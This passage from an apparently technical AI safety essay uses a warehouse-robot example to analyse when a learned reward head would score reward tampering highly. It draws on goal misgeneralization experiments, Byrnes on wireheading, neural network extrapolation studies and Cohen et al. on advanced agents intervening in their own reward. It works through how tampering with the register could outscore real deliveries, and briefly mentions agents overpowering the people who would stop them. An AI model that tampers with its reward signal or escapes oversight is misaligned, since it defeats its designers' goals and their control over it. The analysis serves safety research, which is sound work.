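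The encoder first determines whether the head gets a register feature. If the encoder has to predict camera images, keeping the register's value helps because a monitor beside the shelf displays it. Keeping the value also helps if the encoder has to predict what workers will do, because they clear the shelf only when the indicator light is on.

An encoder that only has to support reward prediction could store a single number for both "shelf full" and "register at 1", since the two never differ in the log. If the register read 1 above an empty shelf, the value of that number would depend on the encoder, and the reward head would predict reward from that value.

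### The coin at the end of the level

Some experiments with game-playing agents test what a network learns when two cues always appear together. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the character could reach.

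The agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They still dodged obstacles competently, so unfamiliar conditions hadn't made them fail altogether. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as though it were pursuing a different reward. The program-generated training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the end.

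An agent can pick up a coin that happens to be on its way, so success rates in this game should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the small difference may arise only because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

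These agents choose actions directly and have no reward head. Their closest equivalent is the *critic*, a network that estimates future reward during training, much as a value head does. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level, which came with the reward, rather than from the coin that produced it.

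The agent's critic and its policy learned different cues, even though both networks trained on the same rewards in the same levels. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked as the character touched the wall, but the character went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. A planner that adds a reward head's output to a value head's output could have the same kind of mismatch, with only one of the two heads giving weight to the register.

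A different test compares two visible cues, which is nearer to the choice between shelf and register. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent strongly preferred colour, even though colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training. Across their experiments, the researchers also found the same behaviour with several random seeds. That counts against the choice between tied cues being random, at least in these games, although few people would have confidently predicted colour in advance.

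Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because they come up more often. They illustrate the second case with a maze in which keys open chests and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. They trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

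A network does not always use a reward signal that it can see. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The agent's observations included its past reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward. Following had worked in training, so the agent probably had little need to check its reward.

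All of this is indirect evidence about reward heads. A policy can go right without any part of it predicting that going right leads to reward. The critic result is better evidence, but a critic predicts total future reward, and in training a character near the end of the level was about to receive reward. A reward head predicts the reward for a single step, which in CoinRun came only when the character touched the coin.

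### How credit reaches the register

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, offers an account of which concepts a planner comes to value. His agent is much like the warehouse robot. It predicts consequences, scores them with learned reward and value functions, and cannot run the real reward function on hypothetical cases. When the reward differs from the prediction, a separate process adjusts the learned functions. That process does not understand the world, so it may assign credit for the difference to whatever the agent's world model was representing at the time. The linear head's update rule, error times feature, is about the simplest version of this.

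Byrnes uses *wireheading* to mean an agent's pursuit of its own reward signal. He thinks several details of credit assignment affect whether an agent develops a drive to wirehead, and the linear head can show how much those details matter.

Timing can affect which feature the head reads. If credit goes mainly to things that come just before the reward, the reward signal comes too late to get much. Suppose the robot sees the register at the start of each step, and the camera program updates it at the end. When a box arrives, the robot sees a full shelf and an old 0 in the register, and the log records a reward of 1. By the next step a worker has cleared the shelf, so the robot sees an empty shelf and an old 1, and the log records a reward of 0. Only $w_t=1$ and $w_g=0$ fit both rows. The one-step delay therefore produces the shelf head, which gives no reward for tampering.

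Another is a tendency that Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". Once the agent can predict a reward accurately, the error disappears and nothing else gets credit for it. If the monitor that shows the register is installed after the head has learned $w_t=1$, the register gets no weight. If $w_t$ has only reached 0.6 by then, the two features divide the remaining 0.4 equally and end at 0.8 and 0.2. Weight decay slowly undoes this head start, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a 1 and a 0. Using weight decay to shrink the weights on the silent features therefore also moves credit towards the register.

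Byrnes adds that the credit process may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts, though he says he is still confused about how this works in the brain. It isn't obvious which feature this would favour in the warehouse, because a digit on a screen and a large brown box are both easy to detect.

He concludes that an agent trained this way may or may not want the reward signal. If it does, he expects a weak drive, in which reward is one desirable thing among several, to be more likely than a strong one, in which nothing else matters. He hopes that the agent's other desires and some caution about drastic plans would then keep it from doing serious harm. In the running example, however, a weak drive with a register weight of 0.2 still beats two deliveries, because the planner counts it at every step, for a total of 3 over 15 steps.

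In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an agent whose reward comes from a person pressing a button on a wall. If the agent can see the press on video just before each reward arrives, he expects the press to be credited with the reward after a few repetitions. Telling the agent about the button would not have this effect, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing that they exist.

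This fits the argument from features quite well. The agent learns from experience to value the sight of the button being pressed. A plan to seize the button then scores high because it leads to more presses, even if the agent has never seized anything. One remedy he discusses is to hide the button and deliver the reward while the agent is paused, so that the credit goes to the work itself. He still thinks the overall plan is bad.

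A commenter on another of Byrnes's posts objected that this sort of story is too tidy, and that a learned value function would more likely be a complicated stand-in for reward that fails in alien ways far from the agent's training data. If so, asking whether the head reads the shelf or the register may be the wrong question, because the features it uses may not match anything people have a name for. The experiments above give some support to each side. "Go right" and "prefer yellow" are easy to understand, but Langosco and colleagues grant that other goals could explain the same behaviour, and they had to run extra tests to tell "go right" from "go to the wall".

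Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects mistakes of this kind. It tries the plan, receives the real reward, and updates its value function. He makes an exception for plans that can't be undone. He writes in *Reward Function Design* that updating afterward is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

Correction comes late for the robot, and it also pushes the head in the wrong direction. If the robot writes 100 to the register because the head relies on a strange proxy for reward, the log records 100, and training on that log then trains the head to predict high reward for writing to the register. If the head scores tampering low, the planner never selects it, so the low score is never tested.

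### Whether more varied training would help

Researchers usually address goal misgeneralization by varying the training until the cues no longer always appear together, and in these experiments it often works. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and placing it at random more often helped further. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, they had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

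Shah and colleagues report something similar in a grid world where apples give reward and shields only protect the agent from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

Moving the coin works because the game still gives reward for reaching the coin. Varying the robot's warehouses, shelves, lighting and boxes would not work in the same way, because the log copies its reward from the register. The logged reward equals the register's value at the moment of copying, wherever the box is and however much the warehouse varies.

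Variety can make things worse. Suppose the camera program sometimes misses a box in poor light. The log then has rows with a full shelf, a 0 in the register and a reward of 0. The only linear head that fits both these rows and ordinary deliveries has $w_t=0$ and $w_g=1$. With one such error for every 50 correct deliveries, the weight shifts from the shelf to the register about 200 times more slowly than the head learns to predict deliveries. If training stops early, the weight would still be split almost evenly between the two, but with enough training the head becomes the register head.

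The one-step delay is one way around this that doesn't involve tampering, because it separates the reward from what the robot sees of the register, even though the register itself still matches the log. *CoinRun* tried another, using a second agent that continued learning in levels where the coin had moved but got no reward information there. That agent turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. Similarly, the robot could observe hacked registers above empty shelves without being told the reward, but its data would then no longer be free of tampering.

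Staff could also audit the log and correct the camera's mistakes. If they change the reward for a missed box from 0 to 1, the log will contain rows in which the reward matches the shelf but not the register. A linear head that fits those rows has all its weight on the shelf. The audit then becomes part of the reward channel, and if the robot can see the auditor's entries, they become another feature that always matches the reward.

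## What smoothness implies near the training data and far from it

Comparing a state with those in the training data might let us predict its score without finding out which features the head reads. Trained networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so an unfamiliar state should score about the same as the familiar states closest to it. For example, if the log contains many empty shelves that earned 0, an empty shelf with a hacked register should also score about 0.

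Smoothness helps predict a tampered state's score when that state is close to something in the training data. Farther out, smoothness allows almost any score, and the result depends on the type of model. Some models return to a default value, some extrapolate in a straight line, and some move towards the average reward in their training data.

### How far a smooth score can move

A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance:

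$$|\hat r(x)-\hat r(x')|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Suppose $L=0.5$ and the head outputs 0.4 for some state in the log. At a distance of 0.2 from that state, the output can differ by at most 0.1, so it must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. At a distance of 10, it can differ by up to 5, so it can be anything from −4.6 to 5.4.

Now suppose the robot has often stood idle at the desk beside an empty shelf, with a reward of 0, and that writing to the register moves the latent state by only 0.2. The head's output must then stay within 0.1 of the idle reward, so it can be at most 0.1 per step. Over the 15 tampered steps of the earlier plan, the total is at most 1.5, less than the 2 that deliveries earn. Tampering can score higher than deliveries only if it moves the latent state by more than about 0.27.

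By the same reasoning, tampering that ends up close to a full shelf gets a high score. At a distance of 0.2 from a state that scores 1, the head outputs at least 0.9 per step, for a total of at least 13.5.

The log also sets a minimum for $L$. A box resting on the edge of the shelf and a box that has just slipped off may have latent states only 0.05 apart, with rewards of 1 and 0. A head that fits both needs an $L$ of at least 20. At a distance of 0.2, the bound is then plus or minus 4, too wide to be useful for comparing plans. A head can be steep at the edge of the shelf and nearly flat everywhere else, in which case a bound based on its steepest point is very loose for the flat parts.

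It's also hard to show that a deep network has a small $L$. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to 2, multiplying the ten limits gives an upper bound of 1,024, though the true constant may be far smaller. Developers can measure how quickly the output changes around logged states, but it may change faster around states that nobody has logged.

In the three-feature version of the warehouse, even the smoothest possible head could give the tampered state a range of scores. The delivered state $(1,1,0)$ and the empty shelf $(0,0,0)$ are $\sqrt2$ apart and their rewards differ by 1, so $L$ must be at least $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The tampered state $(0,1,1)$ is also $\sqrt2$ from each of them. With $L$ at this minimum, the empty shelf limits the tampered state's score to between −1 and 1, and the delivery limits it to between 0 and 2. The score can therefore be anything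 from 0 to 1, and the 15 tampered steps can total anything from 0 to 15. If the robot writes 100, the allowed range per step is about −69 to 71.

### Models that return to a default value

A Gaussian process is a regression method with an explicit rule for how quickly evidence fades with distance. It starts with a default value for the function everywhere, called the *prior mean*, and a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which controls how strongly an observation at one point affects the prediction at another. With a prior mean of zero and noiseless observations $y$ at the points $X$, the prediction at a new point is

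$$\mu(x^*)=k(x^*,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,y.$$

The squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, equals $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two points and $\ell$ is a *length-scale*. With a single observation, the formula reduces to the observed value times the kernel. The result is 0.61 of the observed value at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.011 at three.

Suppose that observation is a delivery with a reward of 1. A tampered state one length-scale away has a predicted reward of 0.61 per step and a total of 9.1, so tampering wins easily. At two length-scales the total is 2.03 and tampering barely wins. At three the total is 0.17 and tampering loses. Idle states in the log would usually lower the prediction further, so tampering would start to lose at a shorter distance from the delivery.

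Beyond that, only the prior mean matters, and developers choose it. If they subtract the average logged reward before fitting and add it back afterwards, a distant state scores 0.1 per step in the warehouse, and the robot doesn't choose tampering. If they choose an optimistic default of 0.5 to encourage the robot to explore, every distant state scores high, including the tampered ones.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result for classifiers built from the same bell-shaped functions. Far from the training data, such a classifier gives nearly equal probability to every class. Hein and colleagues consider it an important open problem to get the same behaviour from a neural network.

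*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies extrapolation using a connection between ordinary neural networks and Gaussian processes. When a network with infinitely wide layers is trained in small enough steps until it fits its data, its output, averaged over random starting weights, equals the prediction of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's architecture. For a standard fully connected network, that kernel grows as the inputs get larger rather than fading with distance, so the network has no default value to return to.

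### Straight lines far from the data

Many networks use the *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs.

Multiplying every input by the same, increasingly large number traces a straight path from the origin, called a ray. Hein and colleagues prove that a ray eventually stays in one region. There are finitely many regions, and they are convex, so a ray can't leave one and come back to it. Once the ray reaches its last region, the output changes at a constant rate.

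Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a ReLU network's predictions along a ray usually become nearly linear soon after the ray leaves the training data. They prove that in a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error, the slope along a ray comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$. They then trained networks with different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. Every fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line.

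Whether a planner favors writing large numbers then depends on the sign of the slope. Suppose the head's output rises by 0.01 for each unit the robot adds to the register, starting from 0. Writing 14 gives 0.14 per step, which beats two deliveries, and writing a million gives 10,000 per step. With any positive slope, a large enough number will outscore any ordinary plan. With a slope of −0.01, writing large positive numbers loses by a margin that grows with the number. Large negative numbers might win instead, but the slope can be different below 0, so they might lose too.

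Extrapolating in a straight line can give the correct prediction. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate poorly when the true function is quadratic, a cosine or a square root, but well when it is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. The register's reading is a linear function of the features, since the logged reward equals $g$. With sufficiently varied data, the network would learn this function and correctly predict a logged reward of 100 after the robot writes 100.

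The warehouse data don't vary enough. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or when some inputs had only one sign. The robot's log has both problems, because $m$ is always 0 and neither $t$ nor $g$ is ever negative. The log also never pairs a full shelf with a 0 in the register or an empty shelf with a 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that missing combinations like these help explain why networks extrapolate badly when the training data contain misleading correlations, such as when every picture of a camel shows a desert.

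A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the total. If each score changes linearly along a ray, the score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the probability of its class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues showed that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition that a trained network would hardly ever violate.

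They tested this with image classifiers, multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9 percent confident. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Most of the resulting inputs weren't valid images because they had pixel values outside the permitted range. But limiting the size of the inputs doesn't by itself prevent high confidence on noise. When the researchers clipped the values back into range, the two classifiers were still more than 95 percent confident about 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the inputs, respectively.

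Hein and colleagues also trained classifiers to give low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to raise their confidence. On plain noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence fell from 0.825 to 0.100, which is an even split among ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other categories, average confidence was 0.764 with or without this training. A developer could likewise train the reward head to output 0 for random latent states. But a scene of a robot at a keyboard looks much more like other warehouse scenes than like noise, so this training might hardly affect the scene's score.

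### Stopping the growth with one layer

Ziomek and colleagues found that *layer normalization*, a standard network component, can stop the output from growing without limit. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every value doesn't change the result. They prove that in an infinitely wide network trained until it fits its data, a single such operation keeps the average output bounded for every possible input. They also prove that some training sets make the average output grow without limit in networks that have no layer normalization.

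They also trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the standard networks usually continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with layer normalization quickly levelled off. In a more realistic test, they trained networks to predict a structural measurement of smaller proteins, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalization reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for the standard network. On held-out smaller proteins, the two were almost equal, at about 0.60 and 0.58.

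The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. An infinitely wide network trained from ordinary random weights doesn't end up with such weights. The bound also gets looser with more data and with near-duplicate inputs, and a robot's log is large and has many near-duplicates. Ziomek and colleagues say their worst-case bound may be far from tight.

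Tampering can outscore deliveries even under a tight bound, because a bounded score can still be high. Suppose the head's output rises towards 1 as the register goes from 0 to 1, then levels off at 1.2. Writing a million then scores only slightly higher than writing 1, but the tampering plan still totals 18, while deliveries total 2.

### Drift towards the average reward

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, such as when photographs are blurred, noisy or unusual, a network's outputs tend to move towards one constant value instead of growing linearly. This value is often close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input, which is the average of the training targets for squared error and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier.

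The researchers trained image and text networks on eight datasets, using three loss functions and five training runs each. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. They then measured how far the networks' outputs were from the best constant prediction. In most comparisons, outputs were closer to that constant on the more unfamiliar test sets. To make the shift from the training data larger, the researchers limited one test set to reviews that the network had misclassified. That could exaggerate the effect, since networks are often less confident about inputs they get wrong.

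Kang and colleagues traced the drift to shrinking features. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input tends to produce features that point in other directions, so less of the signal gets through. After several layers, little of the signal is left, and the output comes mostly from the *biases*, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant.

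They also offer a partial theoretical explanation for a simplified deep ReLU classifier. Each layer's weights end up responding to nearly a single direction, so unfamiliar features can easily vanish. The final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the two classes, and it matches the best constant if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. This might not hold in the warehouse, where full shelves are rare in the log but borderline cases could be evenly split between boxes just on the shelf and boxes just off it. If a reward head behaved the same way, its default could be closer to 0.5 than to 0.1.

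In one of their experiments, a network much like a reward head took a photograph as input and predicted the reward for naming each of ten categories and for abstaining. A correct name earned 1, a wrong name earned −4, and abstaining earned 0, so the average reward for naming any given category was −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the photographs, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for naming and 0 for abstaining, and the agent abstained more often. An agent that used a standard classifier, with no predicted rewards, almost never abstained.

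This caution comes from the reward values the researchers chose and isn't built into the agent. If a wrong name instead earned 0 and abstaining earned 0.05, the average reward for naming a category would be 0.1, and the same drift would make the agent guess at photographs it can't recognise. In this setting, the agent is cautious only if the cautious option has the highest average reward.

In the warehouse, the drift gives each tampered step the average logged reward. The average depends on where the data come from and how the developers sample them:

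| Training data | Average reward | Total for 15 tampered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early, clumsy attempts | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Steady deliveries, one every ten steps | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Half successes and half failures in every batch | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The best ordinary plan earns 2, so tampering scores lower in the first two cases. In general, an ordinary plan outscores tampering if a tampered step scores the past average and the planner can beat that average without tampering. Developers use a planner to improve on past behaviour, so this comparison tends to favour ordinary plans.

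The rule has exceptions. In the third case, the developers have oversampled the rare successes to speed up learning, which raises the average the head learns above anything the robot can earn. The starting state also matters. If no boxes will arrive for the next 20 steps, the best ordinary plan earns 0, and tampering scores higher, at 1.5. An agent trained on recordings of a much better operator could have the same problem all the time, because it can't match the average in its data.

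### Larger inputs and stranger inputs

These seemingly contradictory results mostly concern different ways of leaving the training data. Xu et al. and Hein et al. studied inputs that keep getting larger, while Kang et al. mostly tested inputs that are strange without being larger, such as sketches, blurred faces and rotated digits. The images in Kang et al. also had many thousands of pixels, whereas the clearest illustrations of linear growth come from networks with one or two input variables.

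Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions explains part of the difference. In a very high-dimensional space, two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so the conditions for unlimited growth are unlikely to hold. The kernel of a wide ReLU network is also roughly constant in such a space until the inputs become quite large, so predictions vary little over a large region outside the data. Normalization explains less of the difference. Kang and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated part of their analysis with layer normalization, with batch normalization (a similar operation that uses statistics from a batch of inputs) and with neither.

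Some of Hein and colleagues' figures fit both accounts. Their standard CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test photographs and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. The drop is in the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but 0.800 is still far from the even split of 0.1. A partial drift might not stop the robot. If a tampered state starts out looking like a delivery and the drift moves its score two-thirds of the way from 1 to 0.1, it still scores 0.4 per step and totals 6.

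Kang and colleagues also report exceptions in which outputs moved away from the average. Digits that they had deliberately altered to mislead the network produced larger features than ordinary digits did. A planner that searches for high scores may find inputs of this kind. The other exception arose without such a search, in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The network behaved as expected when the researchers blurred the faces, but it predicted higher and higher ages as they added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

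The speckled faces were unfamiliar, but they appear to have strongly activated a feature that the network used. Tampering could also strongly activate such a feature if the head reads the register. Suppose the head outputs 0.1 by default, a "delivery" feature adds 0.9 when fully active, and an "idle" feature subtracts 0.1. A tampered state that activates neither feature scores 0.1 and loses. If it activates the delivery feature at 4 percent of full strength, it scores 0.136 per step, totals 2.04 and wins. If the feature's strength grows with the number in the register, the robot can increase the score by writing a larger number.

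A strange scene around the keyboard would tend to pull the score towards the average, while the number in the register could push it up. The pull towards the average protects the robot only if the network detects almost no similarity between tampering and a delivery.

### What counts as far in a real latent state

For a reward head, distance means distance between latent states, and many agents limit how large these states can get. TD-MPC2, the robot-control agent described earlier, divides its latent state into groups and applies a softmax to each, a step Hansen and colleagues call SimNorm. The numbers in each group are then positive and add up to 1, so a planner cannot move arbitrarily far in any direction in this space. TD-MPC2 also applies layer normalization after the intermediate layers of all its networks.

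The limit still allows large differences in predicted reward. Two latent states can differ by up to $\sqrt2$ in each group, so with 64 groups, for instance, they can be about 11.3 apart. A head with $L=0.5$ could then output up to 5.7 for a state that far from an idle one.

DreamerV3 by Hafner and colleagues instead represents each moment as a list of discrete codes, like a form with a fixed set of answers to each question. The reward head receives these codes together with a recurrent state, a vector of numbers that summarises what came before. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, a later journal version, keeps this arrangement. A discrete code can't become ten times larger than it was in training. A tampered state is unfamiliar when it has a new combination of codes, a code that rarely appeared in training, or an unusual recurrent state.

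The way DreamerV3 samples codes may make small changes of code safer. It picks each code's value at random, with 1 percent of the probability always spread evenly over all possible values. If a code has 32 possible values, each value has at least a 1 in 3,200 chance of being picked at each step. The reward head therefore trains on many ordinary scenes in which a single code is wrong, with the ordinary reward as the target. This should make its prediction less sensitive to one wrong code. If tampering changes only one code in an idle scene, and that code carries little information about reward in the log, tampering will probably get the same score as the idle scene. If tampering changes ten codes at once, the head will have seen almost no accidental errors with that combination in training.

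Developers haven't settled on one format for representing states. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) describes a test that replaced SimNorm in TD-MPC2 with discrete codes, which helped somewhat on ten simulated control tasks and made little difference on ten robot-manipulation tasks. The test measured ordinary performance, so it doesn't show which format leads to better scores for unfamiliar states. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, compresses video frames into continuous representations rather than discrete codes.

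Whether tampering is near an idle state also depends on what the latent state has learned to represent. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct its sensor inputs, and much less on learning to predict rewards. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports that, in a reproduction of Dreamer 4, adding reward prediction to the last stage of the world model's training barely changed reconstruction quality on held-out data, from 35.67 to 35.68 decibels.

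In models like these, scenes that look alike probably have similar latent states, even if their rewards differ. If the only visible sign of tampering is a changed digit on a monitor, the tampered state may be very close to an idle one and get the same score of 0. An open command window and a robot arm over a keyboard would put the tampered state farther from the idle one.

### The highest score that the output allows

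Many reward heads also limit their output. DreamerV3's head assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values, called *bins*, and predicts their probability-weighted average, so its prediction can never be higher than the highest bin. Training splits the target for each logged reward between the two nearest bins. Hafner and colleagues cite MuZero, among others, for this encoding.

The bins have to cover a wide range because these agents are supposed to work on many tasks without adjustment. In one set of tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero's total score was 962 in the Atari game Bank Heist and about 1.65 million in Atlantis. DreamerV3 spaces its bins evenly from −20 to 20 and then stretches them with the function

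$$\operatorname{symexp}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|}-1).$$

The highest bin is therefore $e^{20}-1$, or about 485 million. The reproduction of Dreamer 4 has 255 bins and a range of −10 to 10 before stretching. For the robot, the limits work out as follows:

| Reward head | Highest reward per step | Highest total for 15 tampered steps |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | about 485 million | about 7.3 billion |
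| Dreamer 4 reproduction | about 22,025 | about 330,000 |
| A head with a top bin of 1 | 1 | 15 |

The first two limits are so high that they hardly constrain the robot. DreamerV3's value head uses the same kind of output and has the same limit.

With bins this far apart, tiny probabilities can matter. If an unfamiliar state causes DreamerV3's head to give the top bin a probability of one in a billion, that adds about 0.49 to the predicted reward, unless probability on the bottom bin cancels it. This is more than three times the reward per step that tampering needs to beat deliveries. Hafner and colleagues found a version of this problem at the start of training, when randomly initialised heads could predict large rewards and delay learning. They solved it by initialising the head's output weights to zero.

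This fix may also limit what the head can output for a tampered state. Suppose the log contains only rewards of 0 and 1, and the biases in the output layer also start at zero. Training raises the probabilities of the bins nearest to 0 and 1 and lowers all the others. Those other bins start out equal and receive identical updates, so their probabilities stay equal, even in a tampered state. Their positions are symmetric around zero, so they almost cancel out in the average. The prediction then can't exceed the value of the bin just above 1, even if the robot writes a million to the register.

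The argument fails if anything in training affects the unused bins differently, such as random starting weights. It also depends on which rewards are in the log. If the developers once gave a bonus of 1,000 for clearing a backlog, the bins near that value are no longer unused, and the head can output about 1,000 for a state that isn't in the log.

A head with bins can also drift towards the average logged reward. Its best constant prediction gives each bin its share of the logged rewards, and the average of the bins under those weights is the average logged reward. In the warehouse that is again 0.1 per step, so tampering loses. If the head instead behaves like one of Hein and colleagues' classifiers, it puts nearly all the probability on a single bin. The tampered state then scores close to that bin's value, which may be 0 or near 1.

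In the second case tampering totals about 15, so a limit near the highest logged reward isn't enough to prevent it. To guarantee that deliveries score higher than tampering, the limit would have to be below 2/15. But then the head couldn't predict the reward of 1 for a delivery, and predicted reward would no longer lead the planner to deliver boxes.

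## Whether tampering is the simplest explanation of past reward

In the last two arguments, the head's predicted score for tampering depended on how closely tampering resembled states in the log. A more capable learner might instead look for what caused its past rewards and use that explanation to score new cases. A robot that understood cameras, programs and memory cells could notice that every rewarded step in its log had a 1 in the register as well as a box on the shelf. If it concluded that the reward depended on the 1 rather than the box, it would expect a high reward for writing a 1 itself, however strange the scene at the keyboard looked.

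If this argument works, better learners are more likely to score tampering high. Some researchers go further and call that score correct.

### Two explanations that fit every past reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Cohen explains the paper's main example in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box shows, without error, how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

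Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The *distal hypothesis* is that reward tracks the thing in the world the designers meant to reward, which the box reports. The *proximal hypothesis* is that reward tracks the signal itself, here the number the camera records. In the warehouse, reward comes from a box on the shelf under the distal hypothesis and from the value in the register under the proximal one.

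This is underdetermination again, but an experiment could refute only the distal hypothesis. Suppose the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent would then remember a reward that matched the number on the paper rather than the one on the box, which would rule out that hypothesis. The reward can't match the box instead, because it reaches the agent through the camera. The agent may therefore conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

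The only hypothesis that no experiment can refute is that reward is whatever number the learning software receives at the end of the chain, because the log records that number. The robot can't learn what the designers wanted from this hypothesis. If the robot altered the number after the copying step, the log would no longer match the register, and "reward is the register's value" would be false too.

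The asymmetry also gives the proximal hypothesis no advantage before the first act of tampering. Until then, no experiment has taken place and the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well, so the score for tampering depends on which one the learner favoured to begin with.

### The premises

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions. The case that a capable learner would score tampering high, applied to the robot, needs four premises:

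1. The learner forms hypotheses about what produces its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It doesn't dismiss the proximal hypothesis in advance as far too complicated.
3. Its world model predicts that some available plan would change the signal.
4. It cares about a long enough future, and handles uncertainty well enough, for the possible gain from tampering to outweigh the cost of trying.

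Their other assumptions concern whether an advanced agent could overpower the people who would try to stop it. These affect the robot's score only by changing how long the robot expects the tampered reward to last.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen illustrates the first premise with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts at each game to guess what earns reward and test those guesses. Cohen accepts that the second premise can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards can explain its rewards as the result of winning at chess. The proximal explanation would have to add a planet, a computer on it and a program that simulates the game.

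The fourth premise is about the value of information, and the robot's numbers show how it works. Suppose that trying the keyboard costs one missed delivery, worth 1, and that if the proximal hypothesis is true, reward then rises from 0.1 per step to 1. The robot gains 0.9 per step for the remaining $N$ steps. If it gives the proximal hypothesis probability $p$, the attempt is worthwhile when

$$0.9\,p\,N>1.$$

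This takes 12 steps if $p=0.1$, 112 if $p=0.01$, and about 1.1 billion if $p$ is one in a billion, which is 35 years at one step per second. Cohen therefore sees short-sightedness as a safeguard, since an agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little to gain from such a test.

A planner like TD-MPC2's would not run the test just to learn the answer. It adds up predicted rewards from functions it treats as fixed, so it gives a plan no credit for settling a question. It would choose tampering only if the predicted reward were higher than for the alternatives.

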